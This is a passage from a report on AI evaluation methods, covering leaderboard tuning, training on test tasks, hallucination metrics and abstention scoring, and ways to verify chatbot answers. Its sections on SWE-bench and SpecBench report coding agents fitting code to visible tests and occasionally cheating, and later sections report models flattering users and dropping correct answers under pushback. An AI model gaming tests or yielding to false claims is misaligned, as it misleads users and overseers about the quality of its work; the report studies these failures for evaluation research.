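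Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting how many versions each company could test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead chose to label some scores as uncertain. Under the policy it adopted in May 2025 (LMArena, 2025), if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the model's score remained provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apply a similar label to any model tested anonymously before release, but still allow companies to test several versions. These labels address lucky scores better than they address tuning to voters' taste. Checking for such tuning would require a comparison on a different test.

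### Training on the type of task

Training a model on prompts like those in a test can raise its score on that test much more than its performance on other tasks. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how much improvement human voters would have noticed.

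*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies this effect in base models. Developers can train a model on the type of task a test uses by including questions and answers in the pre-training data, or by choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Neither method requires the test's own questions to be in the training data.

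Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With equal pre-training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests.

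To check whether this kind of training could produce such a lead, they gave it to copies of some of the older models and left the originals unchanged. The trained copies scored about 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When both groups then received the same further training, the difference disappeared.

The newer models' lead also depended on the format of the questions. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability, without listing the options in the prompt. The newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Their lead on MMLU almost vanished when the researchers stopped listing the options. Leaked MMLU answers could not explain the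 similar lead on ARC and HellaSwag, so most of the advantage probably came from practice with multiple-choice questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task legitimate. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare. Training on the test task is also not overfitting in the strict sense if the model does just as well on new questions of the same type. It becomes misleading when people treat a higher MMLU score as proof that a model knows more.

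The remedy is to give all models the same task training before comparing them. Before this training, the Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than the older Pythia models, which did no better than guessing on MMLU. Afterwards, the two families performed about equally well for the same amount of computation.

Equal scores after training do not prove that the models were equally able before it, because working through 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model both mathematics and how to handle the test. The adjusted score is most useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, and less useful to someone who will use it as it is. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the models can at least ask the same questions in two formats. If one model's lead disappears when the format changes, that lead should not count as a lead in knowledge.

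### Writing code to fit the visible tests

Programmers often give a model tests so that it can check and improve its code, but a program can pass these tests without doing everything it should. Unlike Kimi K3.1 Pro's recall of hidden rules, this does not require the model to have seen anything in training, because it is given the tests directly.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined 449 tasks of fixing bugs or adding features in existing software. For each task, a model wrote a solution, and a separate system using the same model wrote a test from the problem description. The researchers then ran the project's own tests, which the model had not seen. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 solutions passed the generated test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the project's tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed the generated test and 58 of those (33.0%) failed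 the project's tests.

These first figures mainly reflect weak tests, because the model had not yet revised its code to pass them. In the next step, Claude received the failures and could revise the code or the test up to 15 times. Another 22 solutions then passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. GPT-4o's rate rose to 35.9%. The 22 tasks were probably harder than average, so revision is not the only possible reason for their high failure rate. When the model could not see the test's text and learned only whether its code had passed, 13 of 18 newly passing solutions still failed the hidden tests.

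Better tests reduce overfitting but do not eliminate it. When Ahmed and colleagues let the models work with the project's own tests for the change, 5.8% of Claude's passing solutions and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke some other function of the software.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect on larger projects. Their 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel with about 110,000 lines of code. An agent receives a full description and visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine the features in ways that the description already requires. The measure is

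gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. In one database program, the commands for selecting, joining and grouping data each worked alone but did not share the information needed to work together. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Deliberate cheating was rare, and most failures involved either features that did not work together or unusual cases.

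Such failures could be worse in larger projects. The gap exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. But project size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap for any one program. More attempts did not reliably help. In an earlier study of code for graphics chips, which *SpecBench* includes as an appendix, success on the visible measure exceeded success in realistic use by 26 points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100. Choosing the version that scores best on a visible test can therefore favour code that fits the test, just as it can favour a lucky model.

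Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent has exploited the visible tests, but ordinary mistakes can also produce one. Suppose each feature works 90% of the time and errors are independent. A test that needs four features will then pass only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, 24 points less often than a test that needs one. If each feature works 98% of the time, the expected gap is only 6 points. An evaluator should calculate the gap expected from ordinary mistakes before blaming overfitting.

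Held-out tests that combine features are still the best remedy here, provided they also cover types of input missing from the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the single-feature tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled combinations of features well but accepted many invalid programs, probably because the large test suite used in its development contained only valid ones.

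Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points for the database task but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler task. Developers can reasonably give an agent more of these tests, but they need to keep a separate set hidden to find out whether the program has improved.

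## Scoring wrong answers separately from "I don't know"

Fresh, altered and hidden tests all measure how many tasks a model gets right. When a model lacks an answer, it can either output "I don't know" or give a false answer, and accuracy counts both as failures. To measure hallucination, an evaluator has to count these separately.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 20.6% of the questions correctly against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But it gave wrong answers to 76.8% of them, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which usually abstained when it could not answer correctly.

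### Six measures from three counts

Suppose a test has N questions, and a model gets C right, gets W wrong and abstains on A, so that C + W + A = N. Then

- accuracy = C/N
- error rate = W/N
- abstention rate = A/N
- conditional hallucination rate = W/(W + A)
- false share of answers given = W/(C + W)
- net score = (C − W)/N, usually multiplied by 100.

For the two OpenAI models, the results are as follows:

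| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Error rate | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstention rate | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| False share of answers given | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 |

The difference in accuracy came from willingness to guess. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would count and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the questions and got about 9% of those right, which raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points.

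The error rate and the conditional hallucination rate can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong and abstains on 2, while another gets 50 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 30. The first has the lower error rate, 8% against 20%. But it gave a wrong answer to 8 of the 10 questions it did not get right, a conditional hallucination rate of 80%, while the second did so on 20 of 50, a rate of 40%.

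To predict how many falsehoods a model will produce on questions like these, an evaluator needs the error rate. The conditional rate describes what the model does when it lacks the answer, so easy questions don't affect it. If the evaluator added 100 questions that both models got right, their error rates would halve to 4% and 10%, but their conditional rates would stay at 80% and 40%.

The conditional rate also has two weaknesses. First, it can be based on very few questions. If a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10, its conditional rate is 50%, but the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way. Second, the rate can get worse when the model improves. With 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions, it is 12/21 ≈ 57%. If the model then learns the answer to one of the nine questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 12/20 = 60%, although the model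 gives no more wrong answers.

An evaluator should therefore publish the three counts, from which readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### When a guess is worth making

A scoring rule determines when guessing pays. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

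p − L(1 − p).

This is greater than zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L).

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. The threshold rises to 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. The net score uses L = 1.

A model that guesses 365 obscure birthdays at random can expect to get one right and 364 wrong. Compared with abstaining, it gains one point if there is no penalty for wrong answers and loses 363 points if L = 1. Any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes these random guesses score worse than abstaining, but discouraging a guess that is 60% likely to be right requires a penalty above 1.5 points.

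An equivalent rule gives no points for a wrong answer and t = L/(1 + L) points for abstaining. For example, if abstaining earns 0.75 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They therefore propose open rubrics, which put the scoring for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the prompt. Under a closed rubric, the model has to answer without this information.

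Even with an open rubric, a model can follow the rule only if it can estimate p. Suppose that L = 3 and a model is 80% confident in each of a group of answers, but only 60% are right. It will answer, because 80% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6 points per question.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the choice of rubric affects which methods look worth adopting. In February 2026 they ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

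They reported the results as average scores with L = 0 and L = 1. Since the first is C/N and the second is (C − W)/N, subtracting one from the other gives the error rate. For GPT-5 under a closed rubric, the two scores were 0.49 and 0.05 without the check, so its error rate was about 44%. With the check they were 0.42 and 0.28, which gives 14%. The same calculation works for all four models (figures without the check → with it, accurate to about a point for the first three columns):

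| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 97% → 23% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 86% → 24% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 92% → 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 48% → 30% |

The check lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points and its error rate by 30 points, so about four in five of the withheld answers were wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check for all four models.

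The next table compares the scores under closed and open rubrics, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check improved every score under an open rubric. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, whereas scoring by accuracy under a closed rubric discourages them.

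But a penalty alone was enough to favour the check, which also improved every score under the closed rubric with L = 1. The gains under the open rubric with L = 0 came from a different method. Wrong answers carried no penalty there, so abstaining had no benefit, and the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

The benefit of open rubrics is clearer in the scores without the check. Telling GPT-5 about the penalty raised its score with L = 1 from 5 to 18. Claude Opus 4.5, which had abstained on a third of the questions, gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess, so a closed test would have underestimated how much it knew.

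Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used each provider's default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the results are not a fair ranking of the four models. They chose the check because it was simple, and other methods may work better. Users rarely state a penalty, so closed rubrics are more realistic. Scoring every response as right, wrong or an abstention also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1837".

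The experiment shows which methods score best under a given rule, but not whether developers would respond to a new rule by building models that hallucinate less. SimpleQA is public, so some of the models may have been trained on its answers.

### How benchmarks grade abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards to find out how common the incentive to guess is. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". These include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), which don't offer abstaining as an option, and SWE-bench, which scores a faulty program the same as an admission that the model could not solve the task.

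The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, a guess may score higher than "I don't know", because a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

The sample is small and dates from June 2025. Kalai and colleagues also note that HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, has hundreds of other tests, some of which reward abstention. For example, in a question from BBQ, a test for social bias, a Christian and a Muslim run from an explosion, and the right answer to who probably planted the bomb is that nobody can tell.

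Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten evaluations, also reports calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. This cannot replace a count of false answers, because a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence.

Some newer tests take abstention into account. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. It also counts hallucination towards its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations on the same test makes up 5%.

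If that 5% is based on the conditional hallucination rate, a model can lower its index by answering one more question correctly. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions scores 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) ≈ 10.04 points from the two parts. If it replaced one abstention with a right answer, it would score 10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00. Using the error rate or the net score instead would avoid this.

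### Current results on AA-Omniscience

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) set the score at 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones.

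The company's "hallucination rate" is a conditional one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Under version 1.1, the company published the following rates:

- GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort: 59% (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 17 November 2026)
- Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort: 50% (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 28 October 2026)
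- Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort: 11% (also 28 October)
- Gemini 4 Argon at high effort: 4% (also 28 October).

"Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

The 59% is how often GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that were false. Calculating the share of all questions it got wrong also requires its accuracy.

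For some models, this follows from the other published figures. If a is the accuracy, h the conditional hallucination rate and n the net score divided by 100, then

n = a − h(1 − a), so a = (n + h)/(1 + h).

Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, so its accuracy was (0.48 + 0.50)/1.50 ≈ 65%, and it gave wrong answers to about 17% of the questions. Artificial Analysis reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra. This puts GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy between about 65% and 79%, and its error rate between 12% and 21%. In the table, the sign ≈ marks calculated figures:

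| Model and effort | Accuracy | Net score | Error rate | False share of answers given | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 67 | ≈12% | ≈13% | ≈57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | ≈65–79% | – | ≈12–21% | ≈14–24% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | ≈65% | 48 | ≈17% | ≈21% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 54 | ≈4–5% | ≈7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 46 | ≈2% | ≈4% | 4% |

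The two Claude models rank in a different order depending on the denominator. Fable 5.2 guesses more often than the other when it lacks the answer, but it lacks the answer less often, so it gives fewer wrong answers in total. It also has the highest net score. Someone who considered a wrong answer three times as bad as a missing one (L = 3) would instead prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, which would score about 44 to 46, compared with about 43 for Fable 5.2. With L = 9, Gemini 4 Argon would score about 30 and Fable 5.2 about −29.

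A model can have a low conditional rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in version 1.1, at 8%. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get such a rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, however few questions it can answer correctly.

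The rate also depends on the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. Anyone publishing a rate should therefore state the effort setting, the version of the test and the date.

The questions are hard and the company removes those that most models can answer, so a typical user will probably see a lower error rate than the table shows. There is little sign that models have memorised the public questions. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones, though one or two models could still have scored higher on the public ones.

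A model's hallucination rate can differ widely between tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2% the same day. On AA-Omniscience, the same model at maximum effort had a rate of 50%. These figures are compatible because they come from different tests. A percentage means little unless the developer states which questions it covers and what the denominator is.

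### Answers based on a supplied document

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test whether an answer is true. If the user supplies a document, the evaluator can also test whether the answer is faithful to it. The evaluator needs some questions that the document answers and some that it does not. The right response to the second group is to say that the information is missing.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, ran a small test of this kind with three older OpenAI models. In 10 of the 50 items, the supplied text contained the answer. In the other 40, the model was supposed to abstain because the text was missing, did not contain the answer or came from two sources that contradicted each other. Some of these prompts also demanded a confident answer.

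Without special instructions, GPT-4o answered when it should have abstained on 30% of the items, GPT-4o-mini on 38% and GPT-3.5-turbo on 50%. Telling the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient reduced these rates to 0%, 0% and 6%, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then also declined one of the 10 questions that the text did answer.

The mix of questions makes abstention look too good. A program that always abstained would score 80% on this test, more than any of the three models scored without the instruction. An evaluator should report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately. It would also be reasonable to accept a reply that describes both sides of a contradiction, since that is more useful than abstaining.

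Hallucination rates depend heavily on the definition of hallucination. In a second test by Hintsanen, the three models received 100 general questions with an empty space where the document should have been. Any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one. All three models answered every question, so their hallucination rate was 100%. This rate measures whether the models followed the rule "use only the document", not how many of their answers were false.

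With longer texts, the evaluator has to choose whether to count individual claims or whole texts. Suppose a model writes 50 summaries with 20 claims each, and 10 of the summaries contain one unsupported claim each. Then 1% of the claims are hallucinated, but 20% of the summaries contain a hallucination. The second figure matters more if one hallucination can spoil the whole document.

Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work with 120 private tasks, takes this stricter view. Three automatic judges grade each document against a list of criteria, and the current version also checks it against the source documents. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. Penalising only material hallucinations allows for the differences in severity that Reiter described in medical summaries, but it adds another judgement that the graders can get wrong.

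### Mistakes by automatic graders

Most of these tests use a language model to mark the answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted every response into right, wrong or not attempted. Such graders make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues mention research in which language-model graders sometimes accepted long but incorrect answers to mathematics problems. If graders are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is long, the test rewards elaborate guesses.

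A few grading errors can greatly change the conditional hallucination rate of an accurate model. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its conditional rate is 10/50 = 20%. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of the right answers, the count of wrong answers rises from 10 to 29. The conditional rate then rises to 29/69 = 42%, while accuracy falls by only 1.9 points.

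Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* corrected the answers to two questions in a test of recall from long documents and replaced the model that checks the answers. The company warned that scores from before and after these changes are not directly comparable.

Hedged answers are harder to grade because there may be no right choice. A grader could count "Probably 1837, but I'm not sure" as wrong, because the date is wrong, or as an abstention, because the model did not present it as fact. Evaluators need to give the grader a rule for such answers in advance. They should also check a random sample of grades by hand, paying extra attention to answers marked wrong, since these affect the conditional rate most.

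### The cost of too much abstention

A model can avoid all hallucinations by never answering. To find out whether it abstains on the right questions, the evaluator can ask for a best guess after each abstention. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, did this with PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. They measured

- error capture: the share of questions the model would get wrong on which it abstains
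- retention: the share of questions the model would get right that it answers.

Their summary measure is error capture + retention − 1. It is 1 if the model abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 0 if abstaining is unrelated to whether its answer would be right. A model that always abstains or always answers therefore scores 0.

When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. The researchers also tried a longer prompt that asked for a confidence level, listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and gave a scoring rule of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability p of being right satisfies p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p >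 70%.

From the published rates, one can work out what GPT-5 mini did with a typical 100 questions:

| | Simple instruction | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 23 | 36 |
| Wrong answers given | 6 | 20 |
| Right answers withheld | 26 | 9 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 45 | 35 |

With the simple instruction, the model withheld more right answers than it gave. Its conditional hallucination rate was 8%, compared with 31% for the longer prompt, but the net scores were almost identical, at about 16. The simple instruction is better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, and the longer prompt is better if it does less. The conditional rate alone does not show this trade-off.

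GPT-5 mini was still overconfident with the longer prompt. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, more than 70% of its answers should have been right, but only about 65% were. For this model, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better. At the same number of answers, 32% were false, compared with 36% with the longer prompt. Averaged over three models, however, the longer prompt improved the summary measure by 28.7% over the best alternative at the same number of answers.

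### Invented references have become rare

Progress can differ between kinds of hallucination. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague retested 50 widely cited behaviours of language models that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Vladimir Gubailovsky writes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, that almost half of the behaviours had practically disappeared from the new models, after about 16 months on average. The newest models almost never cited works that do not exist, but three weaknesses had become worse, including the tendency to flatter users.

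This is a substantial improvement, and it fits the argument that missing facts alone never made invented references inevitable.

But the study reused prompts that had been public for up to four years, so some models may have trained on them. And a check for non-existent works would miss real references that don't support the claims attached to them.

Models now invent fewer references, but they still guess at facts. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra's conditional hallucination rate was 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, with both at maximum effort.

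## Judging a single plausible answer without an answer key

An evaluator has to know the right answers to count a model's wrong ones. A user who has received a single answer from a chatbot usually doesn't know the correct one, and may be able to judge the chatbot's answer only by how it reads.

How an answer reads is weak evidence of whether it is correct. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a 2026 experiment in which people rated an eloquent AI system that gave them false information as highly as a curt one that was right. The result does not show that people missed the errors, because they may have noticed some and still rated the system highly for its style.

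A friendly manner has a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people put more trust in more conversational chatbots, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that warmth made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Their participants had fact-checking tools, which some always used and others never used.

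Precise details can mislead too. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recalls asking Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth had co-written. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper was actually a study of poems from community workshops. It did not cover memory, and the 27% figure appeared nowhere in it. To a reader who did not know the paper, the exact percentage would have looked like a sign of care.

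The checks below start with the strongest, which compares the answer with something outside the model.

### External verification

The right check depends on the type of claim:

| Claim | Check | How a false answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Open the original source and find the passage that supports the claim | The source is wrong or out of date |
| A calculation | Redo it with a calculator, or put the result back into the equation | The equation does not describe the problem |
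| A computer program | Run it on cases with known results, including unusual ones | The tests miss the case where it fails |
| A mathematical proof | Translate it into a formal language such as Lean, and let a program check every step | The formal theorem differs from the intended one |

For example, a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year gives the right result for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but not for 1900. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a theorem about differences can have a valid proof and still not mean what its author intended. Formal proof is still the strongest of these checks, and mathematicians now rely on it to check AI solutions to open problems, as the next section describes.

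To check a fact, the user has to confirm that the source exists and then read it. Illingworth's paper was real, but only its text showed that the summary was false. He asks for the original source every time, which takes him about two minutes.

A long answer needs a separate check for each claim. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

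Models can do part of this work if they have good evidence. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers gave models relevant summaries of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The best set-up reached a macro F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. For a verdict such as "false", F1 combines the share of claims the model labelled false that were false and the share of all false claims that it labelled false. Macro F1 averages these scores over all the verdicts, and a perfect score is 1.

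The summaries came from articles in which professionals had already judged claims, so the improvement applies mainly to claims that somebody has already checked. In the same research, reasoning and web search fell short. A correct article on the web doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported that chatbots gave misinformation about some claims even after it had published articles on them.

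Judging an answer is easier for a company that can check it against its own documents. Employees of the Dutch firm AFAS had to check its chatbot's answers before sending them to customers. *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (Fransen, 2026) describes a system that researchers at the University of Groningen developed to compare the answers with the firm's internal documentation. Fransen notes that incorrect answers are often easier to spot than correct ones. A checker can reject an answer after finding one contradiction but needs support for every part to accept it.

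### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Without outside evidence, the user can ask the same question several times. A model that has stored an answer should keep giving it, while a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. But comparing the answers word for word doesn't work, because "Ottawa" and "The capital is Ottawa" are worded differently but mean the same thing.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues solved this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a paper in *Nature*. Their method has four steps:

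1. Ask the question about ten times in separate conversations, with the sampling temperature above zero so that the answers can vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model can judge this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.
4. Treat the answer as suspect if the entropy is above a threshold chosen on questions with known answers.

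In its simplest form, the entropy depends only on the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If nine answers have one meaning and the tenth has another, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats. If the answers fall into groups of 4, 3 and 3, it is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.367 + 0.722 ≈ 1.09 nats. A more detailed version uses the model's probabilities for the sampled answers instead of the counts.

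For a question with only one right answer, the groups also limit how many of the ten answers can be right:

| Groups | Semantic entropy | Possible share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% or 100% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 0%, 10% or 90% |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 | 0%, 30% or 40% |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0% or 10% |

Disagreement therefore proves that at least some of the answers are wrong, but answers can also agree on an error. If a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada ten times, the entropy of its answers is zero and the error goes undetected. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next, and excluded errors that a model repeats because it learned them in training.

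Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and the detector flags 28 answers, 18 of them wrong. A user who checks those 28 against sources will find 18 of the 30 errors. Of the 72 answers that pass, 60 are right, so an answer that passes has an 83% chance of being right, compared with 70% before the detector is used. The other 12 are errors that the model repeats, so more samples won't expose them. The two-answer check in the SimpleQA experiment also missed repeated errors.

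The check can also raise false alarms. "Name a river in France" has many right answers, so a well-informed model may give ten different ones. The check also puts "1837" and "in the 1830s" in separate groups, even though both may be true, because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first.

A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" does not count as another sample, because the earlier conversation affects the reply. International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) covers research, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. If a model drops right answers as well as wrong ones under pressure, a changed answer is little reason to think the first was wrong.

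Asking a different model is more useful. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers, though they may also have been more careful in other ways. Models trained on the same web pages can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

### Asking on different days

Ten samples taken within a minute all come from the same version of a chatbot. Over several weeks, its developer may update the model, its web search may return different pages, and the right answer may change.

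For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. In the first stage, they marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when the wording of the question changed.

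Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found only a few clear failures of consistency, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer. With only 22 questions, the results are better evidence that such failures happen than of how common they are.

The other weaknesses it found are ones that repeating a question can easily miss. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. For example, most adults in England pay for prescriptions, while patients in Scotland do not. A chatbot that describes only the English rule can give the same misleading answer every time.

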